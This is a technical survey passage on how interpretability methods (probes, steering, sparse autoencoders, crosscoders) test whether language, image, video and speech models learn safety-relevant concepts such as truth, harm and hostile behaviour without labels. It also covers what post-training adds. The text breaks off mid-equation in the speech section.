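# Which safety-relevant concepts models learn without labels, and what alignment training adds

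## What does it mean for a model to learn a concept without labels?

Unlabeled pretraining, also called self-supervised learning, trains a neural network on targets taken from the data itself, such as the next word of a text, a hidden patch of a photograph, or a second view of the same image. Explicit supervision uses targets that people create for training, such as class labels, transcripts, example answers, or judgments of which of two answers is better. Training a large language model usually involves both. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Later stages of training, called post-training, turn it into an assistant.

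During pretraining, people choose the data but don't label which sentences are true, which photographs show an injury or which character in a story is lying. The network may still learn to separate such cases because doing so helps it predict, but it may not. Stuhr (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Representation Learning*, observed in work on images that a network can perform worse on the task people care about when that task doesn't match the one it trains on.

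The most important distinctions for AI safety are between truth and falsehood, between harmful and harmless requests, and between one agent or character and another. To find out whether pretraining alone produces these distinctions, and what alignment training (the part of post-training that aims at honest and harmless behaviour) then does with them, researchers need a way to tell whether a network has a concept at all. They look at the network's activations, which are lists of numbers, often several thousand long, that it computes at every layer for every word or image patch. Each list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. If the points for true statements lie in one region and those for false statements in another, the network represents the difference, at least in a weak sense.

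### What each training signal rewards

In next-word prediction, the model reads the start of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Anything that helps the model predict that word lowers the loss, including knowledge of grammar, geography, who is speaking and whether that speaker tends to lie. The loss does not reward truth itself, so where the text contains a common error, the model does best by predicting the error.

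Masked prediction hides some words, image patches or stretches of sound and trains the model to fill them in from their surroundings. A third method crops or recolours one photograph in two ways and trains the network to give both versions nearly the same vector, with an added mechanism to stop it from giving every photograph the same vector. This favours features that survive cropping and recolouring, often those of the object in the picture, and lets the network discard the rest.

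Caption matching, the method behind OpenAI's image model CLIP, rewards the network for placing an image near its own caption and far from other captions. People wrote those captions, but rarely as training labels, so caption supervision falls between unlabeled and labeled training. It rewards the network for learning only what people tend to mention. Class labels are narrower still, because they reward the network only for picking the right category from a fixed list, not for distinguishing between images in the same category.

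Post-training has its own signals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the loss of next-word prediction and applies it to example answers, so it rewards making those answers likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers and rewards the model for raising the better one relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of itself. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each a number, and training pushes up the expected score, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write out what the ideal solution looks like:

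$$q^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting model's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the score, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model refuses a dangerous request 1% of the time and complies 99% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Refusal must then score about 2.3 points higher than compliance (0.5 times the natural logarithm of 99) for the two to become equally likely. This training multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so a behaviour with probability zero would stay at zero whatever its score. But language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so Li and Liu propose asking instead whether the starting model could produce the behaviour within a realistic number of attempts.

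### Directions, probes and their controls

The simplest way to look for a concept is to average. Collect activations $h(s)$ for a set $T$ of true statements and a set $F$ of false ones, and subtract one mean from the other:

$$d = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s \in T} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{s \in F} h(s)$$

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference of means to find directions for truthfulness and refusal. In a made-up two-dimensional example, if true statements average (2, 1) and false ones average (0, 1), the direction is (2, 0). The second coordinate, which might encode sentence length, drops out because its average is the same for both groups. If the true statements had also been longer, the "truth" direction would have partly encoded length, and we couldn't have detected this from the formula alone.

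Researchers compare directions from two models or two datasets using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The direction (2, 0) has a cosine of about 0.95 with (1.8, 0.6) and about 0.10 with (0.2, 2). Whether 0.10 counts as small depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so 0.10 would be six times the chance level. But real activations are concentrated in far fewer dimensions than the model has, and in 20 dimensions the typical value is already 0.22, so researchers need a baseline from the same activations to interpret a cosine.

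A direction can also be used to classify activations or change them. Projecting a new activation onto the direction gives a score, and a threshold on that score makes a simple classifier, or probe, though researchers more often fit a logistic regression to the labelled activations. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs. In the example, adding (2, 0) to the average activation for false statements, (0, 1), gives the average for true statements, (2, 1). Removing the direction means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it, which leaves both averages at (0, 1), so they no longer differ.

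Training a probe requires labels even when the model never saw any. A layer with 4,000 dimensions retains much of its input, including information that later layers don't use, and the labels determine which combination of that information the probe picks out. A linear probe can usually fit any labelling of its training examples if there are fewer examples than dimensions. Good performance on held-out examples shows that the probe has done more than fit arbitrary labels, but it may still have memorised individual words or picked up something that merely correlates with the concept.

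Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check with random labels. Each word type gets a fixed, arbitrary label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The check is imperfect because the control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it fell substantially when the probes read an untrained network.

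Untrained networks are a useful control. Belinkov (2021) points out in the survey *Probing Classifiers* that a probe can decode much even from random features, so training's contribution can be measured only by how much better the probe does on trained ones. For example, Hewitt and Liang found that one layer of the language model ELMo did about as well at part-of-speech tagging as a random representation, but with much higher selectivity.

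Another test is whether a probe transfers to new data. Du and colleagues trained truth probes on five sets of statements, on topics such as inventors, chemical symbols and translations, and tested them on a sixth. On the base model of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were right 77% to 97% of the time. A probe that had only learned the vocabulary of its training topics could not do this. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of cause-and-effect questions, adds matched pairs with nearly the same wording but opposite right answers, and requires the probe's reading to reverse as well.

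Differences in wording can make a probe's high score misleading. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe told two tasks apart with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, because the tasks used different words. A probe can also fail when the concept is present, since the concept may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore treats a failed probe as weak evidence that the concept is absent.

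### Four grades of evidence

None of these controls tests whether the model does anything with what the probe finds. It helps to separate four claims, in rising order of strength:

1. A probe can read the concept from the activations.
2. Adding the concept's direction steers behaviour.
3. The model uses the concept unprompted: on ordinary input, with nobody adding vectors or asking about it, the model's own computation depends on it.
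4. The model acts on the concept: its answers, refusals or other actions follow it.

A probe can read a concept from a model's activations even when changing those activations doesn't change the model's behaviour. In Chameleon-7B, the probe worked at every layer, but interventions began to take effect around layer 5. In BAGEL, another model of text and images, the probe worked in some layers of one pathway, but moving the activations there along a single direction had no effect. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives the clearest demonstration that readable information can go unused, in small networks that process nested brackets. Probes recover how deep the nesting is, how far apart two brackets are in the nesting tree and which bracket opened last. Erasing depth and distance has almost no effect on performance, but blocking the network's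 attention to the last open bracket severely damages it.

Steering can succeed along a direction that the model hardly relies on. Du and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from the base model of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it while the model read harmless prompts raised the refusal rate from 1% to 59%, but removing it while the model read harmful prompts lowered the rate only from 21% to 17%. The removal result calls for caution because a model may hold several copies of the same information, and removing one then shows nothing about the others. Steering, in contrast, can overstate a direction's role. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that an added vector can disturb several features at once or produce the behaviour by a route that the model never takes unaided.

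A model can also use a concept without acting on it, which is harder to detect because it requires a finer measurement than the model's answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had language models judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. An ideal judge would shift the log-odds of the answer "AI" by 2.77 between the two prompts. The six base models shifted theirs by between 0.18 and 1.40 on average, so the stated share did affect their computation. Yet in 24 of 72 comparisons, counting base and post-trained models, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. The same gap between use and action could appear in a case more relevant to safety, when a base model continues the speech of a liar, because the model may have to draw on what is true to write a plausible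 falsehood.

The gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model acts on matters most in practice, because finding truth in the activations can lead people to conclude that the model will tell the truth. Laubrock also tested statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes classified these statements as true or false with accuracy at or near the ceiling in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers.

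### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A probe can find only concepts that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) sorts activations into features without labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a long list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from them with a dictionary $D$ that holds one direction per feature. In the standard form, training minimises $\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises using many features at once. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents. They can test the guess by changing one entry of $z$, rebuilding the activation, adding back the original reconstruction error, and observing the model's output. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) do this for image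 models in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. The features are one of several workable decompositions, and Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of them recur when the same autoencoder is trained from a different random start. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Decodability is Not Causality*, that the features best aligned with a truth probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

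A crosscoder extends the method to two models at once, such as a base model and its chat version. It reads both models' activations on the same text, computes one shared list of feature strengths, and rebuilds each model's activations with a separate dictionary. Each feature therefore has one direction per model, and the relative lengths of the two directions indicate whether the feature is shared or specific to one model. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a feature with equal lengths scores 0.5 and counts as shared, while one whose base direction has zero length scores 1 and appears to come from chat training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these features did not. The sparsity penalty can force a weak base direction to zero even though the base model has the concept, or the crosscoder can represent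 the concept in the base model through a combination of other features. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder produced 3,176 "chat-only" features, many of which also helped explain the base model's activations. A variant that caps the number of active features instead of penalising their size largely avoids the error.

### Selection, rewiring and construction

Post-training could produce a new behaviour in three ways: selection, rewiring or construction. Selection changes how strongly or when the model uses a representation it already has. One hypothesis of this kind is the persona selection model, in which post-training picks out one of many characters learned in pretraining. Rewiring connects an existing representation to a behaviour it did not drive before. Construction creates a representation that the base model lacked.

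Selection, rewiring and construction explain differently why an assistant refuses to give instructions for making a poison. Under selection, the base model could already recognise such a request and decline it, and the assistant now does so more reliably. Under rewiring, the base model represented the request as harmful, but this did not affect whether it complied. Under construction, nothing in the base model distinguished the request from a harmless one. The three accounts predict different results for the same tests on the base model and the assistant.

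| Test | Selection | Rewiring | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the base model | Reads the concept in both models | Reads it in both where the input is represented, and fails more where the answer forms | Does no better than the controls on the base model |
| Steering the base model | Produces the behaviour already | Moves the concept but not the behaviour | Has no effect, even with a direction from the post-trained model |
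| Removing the concept | Weakens the behaviour in both models, wherever it occurs | Weakens it only after post-training | Weakens it only after post-training |
| Crosscoder | Shared feature, often stronger after post-training | Shared feature with new effects | Feature of the post-trained model alone, after checks for artifacts |

Laubrock's experiments provide evidence of rewiring. Probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss at the positions of the text being judged. The short chat messages are the better test of this, because the probes were mostly at ceiling on the longer texts. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, the probes transferred much less well in the upper layers. Laubrock then swapped internal states between the base and SFT versions of Apertus, a Swiss open model, and measured how well the answers distinguished human from AI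 summaries of textbook chapters, on a scale where 0 is chance. The base model scored 0.43 and the SFT version −0.04. Halfway up the network, giving the SFT version the base model's states for the summary changed little (−0.11), but giving it the base model's states for the question after the summary raised its score to 0.41. In lower layers, the summary's states also accounted for part of the difference, so the difference is mostly, but perhaps not entirely, due to rewiring.

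Construction is the easiest of the three to claim by mistake, because a direction can rotate during fine-tuning, and Barez and colleagues note that current crosscoders and SAEs cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one. Transfer tests should therefore run both ways. When Du and colleagues copied the internal states that carry a fact from a base model into its post-trained version, the fact almost always transferred. When they copied them from the post-trained model into the base model, it often did not. They needed both results to conclude that the old representations still work and that post-training has added others.

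Behaviour alone cannot show whether a base model had already learned a concept, so we also have to examine the model's internals. Li and Liu make a similar distinction for outputs, between eliciting what a model could already produce and creating what it could not. By their criterion, a behaviour that appears once in a thousand samples before post-training and nearly every time afterwards has been elicited. But a behaviour that no realistic amount of sampling would have produced may still rest on concepts the base model already had, which post-training combined in a new way.

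## What do image and video models learn without labels about objects, agents and harm?

Researchers can compare training with and without labels more cleanly on images than on text, because they can train the same architecture on class labels, on captions or on photographs alone, and then look for the same concepts in each network. Most of this work concerns objects. Representing objects is a minimum requirement for representing the concepts that matter to safety, since a network must distinguish people from the background to represent one person threatening another.

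### From texture detectors to object outlines

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, made an early comparison of this kind. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each unit of a network (one channel of a layer), they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the outlines of each concept. They measured overlap as intersection over union, which is the area that both regions cover divided by the area that either covers. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each exceed it if they share eight pixels.

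They examined 12 networks that had learned without labels, through tasks such as colouring grey photographs, reassembling a scrambled picture, or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network of the same design that had learned to classify scenes from labels had the most detectors. The training task affected which detectors formed. The colouring network, which saw only grey images, had almost no colour detectors, while the sound network had some object detectors, perhaps because recognising people and cars helps to predict noise. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to write captions, and it developed many object detectors. But it had a newer architecture. People had also written its captions for that dataset, so its training was closer to explicit supervision than CLIP's, which used captions from the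 web.

Counting single units can miss a concept that is spread across many units. Zhou and colleagues showed this by randomly rotating the activations of one layer, which mixes the units but loses no information. The number of distinct detectors fell by 80%, yet after they retrained the layers above, the network classified scenes almost as accurately with the rotation (51.7%) as without it (51.9%). A shortage of object detectors is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned little about objects. The evidence was stronger for the 2017 networks trained without labels, because linear classifiers also did much worse on their features than on those of supervised networks.

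*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on a different crop of the same photograph. The network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes information between them using attention weights. One extra position, the summary token, collects information about the whole image. In DINO's last layer, the summary token's attention traced the outlines of objects, although no outlines were marked in the training data. These outlines were less clear in supervised transformers and in convolutional networks, an older design. A linear classifier trained on DINO's features reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. DINO's training photographs mostly centre on one object, which may have helped.

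*Teaching Matters* (2022) measured how well attention fits objects at every layer by comparing hand-drawn outlines with the patches that together receive 60% of the summary token's attention. In the late layers, supervised transformers and CLIP did much worse than networks trained on images alone. The difference was smaller in the early and middle layers. Supervised networks seem to separate objects from background partway through and then lose the outlines, which a classifier doesn't need once it has the category. Three other label-free methods did about as well as DINO, so the effect doesn't depend on DINO's training method. It doesn't depend only on the last layer's summary token either, since *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) found information about objects spread over many of DINO's attention heads.

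DINO's successors also have information about objects, but a common test misses it. In this test, an algorithm groups the patches of an image into object and background by how similar their features are, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 score far below the original DINO. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) traced the low scores to one subspace of the features, which holds most of their variance and so dominates the similarities. Scaling that subspace down raised the score of a small DINOv2 model on a video test from 23.7 to 69.6 out of 100, and closed most of the gap to DINO overall.

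### How much labels change

If labels were the main source of object knowledge, networks trained without them should make different mistakes. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared eight networks trained without labels with 24 supervised ones, using more than 130,000 human judgements as a reference. They asked whether two networks fail on the same images. Raw agreement is misleading here: two networks that are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images by chance. Their measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

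$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If the two networks in the example agreed on 84% of images, κ would be 0.5. The average κ between people was 0.32. Supervised and unsupervised networks agreed with each other as closely as networks of the same kind did, and neither kind made errors like a person's. Under heavy noise, a standard supervised network classified nearly every image as a knife, and three of the unsupervised networks classified nearly every image as a clock.

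Most of the networks, whether or not they were trained with labels, also relied on texture more than shape. They tended to classify a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant as an elephant. SimCLR, which learns to match two altered versions of a photograph, was a partial exception. It relied on texture in 58% to 61% of its decisions and was more robust to several kinds of distortion. But one supervised network also relied on texture only 61% of the time, and Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether SimCLR's advantage came from its objective or from the alterations it trained on. Their comparison may overstate how similar supervised and self-supervised networks are, because a network trained without labels can't name categories. Each one needed a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels, and this shared last step could produce some of the shared errors.

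Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, avoided that problem by comparing activations directly. They trained the same architecture with SimCLR and with labels on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each layer they computed a table $K$ of the similarities between every pair of images, centred it, and took the cosine between the tables of the two networks:

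$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_1, K_2 \rangle}{\|K_1\|\,\|K_2\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the two layers arrange the images in the same way. The networks were similar through most of their depth and diverged in the last few layers, where each fitted its own objective. SimCLR's last layers became insensitive to cropping and recolouring, while the supervised network's quickly came to reflect the class structure. Learning to ignore these alterations also led SimCLR to separate the ten classes, and linear probes for the classes improved steadily with depth. The supervised network, however, did not become insensitive to the alterations by learning the classes.

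Larger and more recent models show similar overlap. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder jointly on DINOv2, SigLIP (a caption-trained model like CLIP) and a supervised transformer. More than 1,000 of its 6,144 features fired about equally often in all three networks. The hundred or so most important features also fired on the same image patches between 50% and 80% of the time. The features that only DINOv2 used concerned geometry, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted views and the corners of boxes, while some that only SigLIP used concerned text. These figures probably exaggerate the overlap, because training one autoencoder on three networks favours features they share. Only 26% of the joint autoencoder's features closely matched a feature in one trained on DINOv2 alone.

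### One dimension at a time

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) compare DINOv2 more exactly with a supervised transformer of the same size. They ran both models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded only whether each of the 768 numbers, or dimensions, in the final layer was positive or negative. They then tested how well a single dimension could pick out each of 12 broad categories, such as cats, fish or furniture. The score is an AUC, the probability that a random image from the category ranks above a random image from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. DINOv2 had at least one dimension that scored above 0.70 for 9 of the 12 categories, and the supervised network did for 11.

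The difference between nine and eleven is less informative than it looks, because the categories vary so much in size. With only 11 flower photographs, a dimension passes 0.70 if about ten of them share a sign. If the signs were as random as coin tosses, about nine of the 768 dimensions would pass by chance, and DINOv2 has exactly nine. For the 118 dog photographs, DINOv2's best dimension scores 0.666, which is below 0.70 but far above what chance would produce. One layer earlier, both networks have a dimension above 0.70 for each of the 12 categories.

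Combining dimensions gives a steadier measure. Nalagatla and colleagues built an animal detector from the signs of 50 dimensions, weighted equally, and also fitted ordinary probes to the same task.

| Test: animal or not | DINOv2 (no labels) | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes from 50 dimensions (AUC) | 0.831 | 0.977 |
| Logistic regression probe (AUC) | 0.931 | 0.978 |
| Small neural network as probe (AUC) | 0.938 | 0.978 |
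| Nearest neighbour by signs (accuracy, chance 60.2%) | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Letting a probe learn the weights shrinks the gap by about two thirds, from 0.146 to 0.047. Most of the gap therefore comes from how the models encode the concept. Training on labels aligns the concept with individual dimensions, so it can be read by weighting them equally. In DINOv2, the concept is nearly as easy to read, but only with learned weights. This matches the experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which rotation removed the detectors but preserved the information.

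Nalagatla and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to supervision, since the two networks share an architecture and a test set. But the training images also differ. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images from a different collection, while the supervised network learned from ImageNet, whose categories also define the test. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so the supervised network was trained to tell them apart, and its lead on single dimensions is largest for dogs (0.758 against 0.666). For furniture and food, DINOv2's best dimension is slightly better.

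### Accidents in photographs and cartoons

Accidents are harder to learn from pixels than animals are, because a crumpled car, a plane in a field and a cartoon collision look so different. Stevens and colleagues looked for such concepts using sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2. In CLIP, they found one feature that fired on car accidents, crashed planes, cartoon crashes and damaged metal in general. The closest match they found in DINOv2 did not fire reliably on the same pictures, and the photographs that activated it most did not fit the idea of a crash. DINOv2 did have features for parts of these scenes, such as crumpled metal in photographs.

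Stevens and colleagues found the same pattern with countries. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro's skyline, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. DINOv2's closest feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but responded most strongly to lamps. They attribute the difference to the training signal. People use the word "crash" for both the news photograph and the cartoon, so learning to match images with captions leads CLIP to represent the two pictures similarly. Nothing in DINOv2's training has this effect.

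The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Stevens and colleagues chose the features by looking through the images that activate them, and they do not report how many abstract concepts each model has. They started from a concept that CLIP had and looked for it in DINOv2, so they could not have found abstract concepts that only DINOv2 has. They also looked for a single matching feature, so they would have missed a concept that DINOv2 spreads over several. An obvious check would be to train a probe for accidents on DINOv2's activations and test it on cartoons, but they did not report one. In the animal test, a trained probe recovered most of the gap.

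They also did not test whether CLIP uses its accident feature, so the evidence reaches only the first of the four grades, that an observer can read the information. They did run such a test on DINOv2 for a simpler concept, sand. When they suppressed the sand feature, a segmentation layer trained on top of the model relabelled the sand in a beach scene as earth or water and left the rest of the picture almost unchanged. DINOv2 therefore has features for visible materials that a later layer can depend on, but it is still unclear how far its concepts extend beyond what is visible.

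CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images, so the difference could come from the images rather than the captions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, ruled this out by training CLIP and DINO from scratch with the same architecture, dataset and settings, until both had similar accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP's features still responded more to high-level content such as object categories and written text, while DINO's responded more to colour and style. With a language model attached, CLIP did better on questions that involve reading text in the image, and DINO did slightly better on questions about purely visual detail. This supports Stevens and colleagues' explanation, since a feature that responds strongly to style will tend to separate a photograph from a cartoon of the same event. It also shows that models with similar ImageNet accuracy can learn different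 features.

Scale may narrow the gap between models trained with captions and models trained without them. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained Web-DINO, a DINO-style model with 7 billion parameters, on images alone. It matched SigLIP on visual question answering although it had seen a fifth as many images. Performance kept improving with more parameters and data, whereas CLIP-style models levelled off at moderate sizes. The gains over DINOv2 were largest for reading text and charts, which is where Liu and colleagues found the advantage of captions. So a large enough model can learn at least part of what captions seemed to provide from enough images alone.

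However, visual question answering tests abstraction only indirectly. It connects the image network to a language model that has already learned a concept of an accident from text, and training links the two. The image network only has to supply details that the language model can interpret, so Web-DINO could pass by encoding crumpled metal and cartoon smoke separately, without a shared representation. Web-DINO's results do show that image-only training can support semantic tasks, although the comparison of CLIP with DINOv2 might suggest otherwise.

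### Actions and goals

Telling an accident from an attack usually requires knowing what somebody was trying to do, and video carries more of that information than a still image. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a network can learn about actions from ordinary experience. They used 194 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 31 months. They hid 90% of each clip, in blocks of space and time, and trained a network with 633 million parameters to fill in the missing pixels.

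They tested the network on clips of people performing 174 kinds of action, such as pouring, lifting or stretching various objects. They plotted its activations for ten actions that most children can name by 30 months. Before the network had any labels, the clips formed few visible groups. Groups began to appear after fine-tuning on 10 labelled examples of each action, and they became clearer with 50. A network trained on the same labels from random weights, without pretraining, did far worse. So did a network pretrained on single frames from the same child, which suggests that the video model had learned something about motion.

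Some of the actions it learned to recognise involve intention. After 50 labeled examples per class, the right answer was among its top five guesses for 88% of clips of someone trying to pour something and missing, and for 81% of clips of someone pretending to sprinkle air onto something. Random guessing would give 3%. These results don't establish that the model has concepts of trying and pretending, because it could have relied on visible cues such as spilled liquid or an empty hand. The absence of groups before fine-tuning is also only weak evidence that the model lacked these concepts, because a two-dimensional plot of a high-dimensional space can hide structure that a probe would find. The experiment mainly shows that a model trained on unlabeled video can then learn action concepts from few labeled examples.

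Epstein and Vondrick (2020), in *Learning Goals from Failure*, studied goals more directly. They reasoned that a network can't learn from successful actions to separate what a person does from what the person wants, because the two always coincide. They therefore trained a network on videos of mishaps, such as a failed jump, to classify whether each short clip came before, during or after the moment when the action went wrong. People had marked that moment in every video, so the method needs labels, though far simpler ones than descriptions of goals. They also trained the network to detect video segments that were in the wrong order or came from another video, which needs no labels.

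The network classified clips as intentional, transitional or unintentional with 77.9% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. A network pretrained on a large labelled set of human actions and fine-tuned for the task reached 64.0%. Epstein and Vondrick then froze their network and trained a linear layer to describe the goal, or what went wrong, as a subject, a verb and an object. Averaged over the three parts, its first guess was right 36.3% of the time, against 30.0% for the network trained on action labels and 30.4% for a control with random features. The small gain over random features is only weak evidence that the network learned goals. Recognising that something has gone wrong therefore seems much easier to learn than recognising what the person wanted, even with the moment of failure marked.

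### Friendly and hostile behaviour

Goals matter most for safety when they involve other people. Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, measured how closely video models' activations match people's judgements of which social scenes are similar. They showed 245 participants three short clips at a time of everyday interactions between two people, and asked which clip was the odd one out. From the 49,484 answers, they built a table of how similar people found each pair of clips. They then computed the same kind of table from each model's activations, and scored the model by the squared rank correlation between the two tables. Because people disagree with one another, the highest score a model could be expected to reach was 0.213.

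They then fine-tuned several of the models on the judgements for 200 of the clips, changing fewer than 2% of the parameters, and tested all models on the other 50.

| Model | Original training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet, reading captions of the clips | Text | 0.134 | – |
| CLIP, on still frames | Captions | 0.127 | 0.156 |
| X3D-M | Action labels | 0.124 | – |
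| TimeSformer | Action labels | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Unlabeled video | 0.087 | 0.172 |
| VideoMAE | Unlabeled video | 0.087 | 0.124 |
| DINO, on still frames | Unlabeled images | 0.075 | – |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (small version) | Unlabeled video | 0.058 | 0.165 |

Before fine-tuning, the models trained without labels or captions scored lowest. A text model given only one-sentence descriptions of the videos did best. CLIP saw only seven frames of each clip but did better than V-JEPA 2, which had been trained on about a million hours of video. This order fits the earlier results on accidents, since captions tend to mention what people are doing together. The test has only 50 clips, so the small differences near the top of the table mean little.

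After fine-tuning, V-JEPA 2 ranked first, above the text model. Garcia and Isik conclude that the pretrained models already contained the social information and that the human judgements only made it usable. Fine-tuning changed only 2% of the parameters, which supports this conclusion. So does a control in which they replaced the human judgements with similarities computed from the captions. V-JEPA 2.1 then reached only 0.123, so fine-tuning on human judgements had not simply taught it to match descriptions of the clips. But changing 2% of a network's parameters can still create new features. Without a probe for the same social distinctions before and after fine-tuning, we can't tell whether fine-tuning created new features or made existing ones usable.

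They did run such a probe on a different set of videos, in which simple geometric shapes help, chase or hinder each other in a flat world. The shapes have no faces or bodies, so the only clue to their relationship is how they move. A probe on the pretrained V-JEPA 2.1 classified the interactions as friendly, neutral or adversarial with 55% accuracy, where chance is 33%. After fine-tuning on the human judgements, accuracy rose to 81%, close to the 83% agreement between people. It improved most for adversarial interactions. None of the fine-tuning clips showed shapes, so the model must have learned something about interaction that carries over to them.

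The 55% is evidence that a network can learn something about hostile behaviour from unlabeled video, since the probe did better than chance before the model had seen any human judgements. The result is modest, and a probe could reach it from speed and distance alone, because chasing looks different from ignoring. Human judgements also helped most with adversarial behaviour, so it may be one of the parts of social life that models learn least well through prediction. The change in V-JEPA 2.1's attention fits this, because a network needs to follow both people to tell help from hindrance. Before fine-tuning, its attention concentrated on a single region of each frame, such as one person's torso. Afterwards, it covered both people, their gaze and their hands.

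### Violent and unsafe images

None of these studies tests the concept of harm itself. None trains a probe for violent or unsafe images on both an image-only model and a caption-trained one, so they don't show whether the two differ. The closest evidence from the image studies is the accident feature, but it is based on hand-picked examples. The feature also activates on damaged metal in general, which doesn't necessarily involve injury. The closest evidence from video is the test with hostile shapes, which includes no physical injury and no caption-trained model.

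There is reason to expect captions to help, because people who describe a violent picture usually mention the violence, so caption matching rewards a network for representing it. Predicting hidden patches or matching two crops of a photograph rewards only what is useful for those tasks. Recognising blood, weapons and frightened faces may be useful for them without the network ever grouping these things together. If so, an image-only network would recognise things associated with harm but lack the concept. The animal test is a reason not to assume this, because a crude reading of its results also suggested that labels had added far more than they had.

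Liu and colleagues trained two networks that differ only in whether they were trained with captions, so the pair would suit a direct test. The test images would need to differ in harm and little else. For example, one could show a surgeon holding a blade over somebody, and another an attacker doing the same. A probe trained on photographs to detect the difference would then have to detect it in drawings too.

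## What do speech models learn about a speaker without labels?

A speech recording contains words, the speaker's voice and often a mood, while a transcript labels only the words. Researchers can train a network on raw audio, fine-tune it on transcripts, and check what happens to its information about the speaker. Voices also matter for safety because people often try to judge from a voice whether someone is afraid, angry or lying.

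### How the models learn from raw audio

In the best-known models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, convolutional layers turn the sound wave into one vector for every 20 milliseconds, and a transformer relates these vectors to one another. All three learn by masked prediction, which means filling in hidden stretches of a recording.

wav2vec 2.0 does this by picking the right sound out of a line-up. One module matches each short stretch of sound to an entry in a learned codebook. At each hidden position $t$, the model compares the transformer's output $c_t$ with the correct entry $q_t$ and with 100 entries from other hidden positions in the same recording:

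$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{q}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q)/\kappa)}$$

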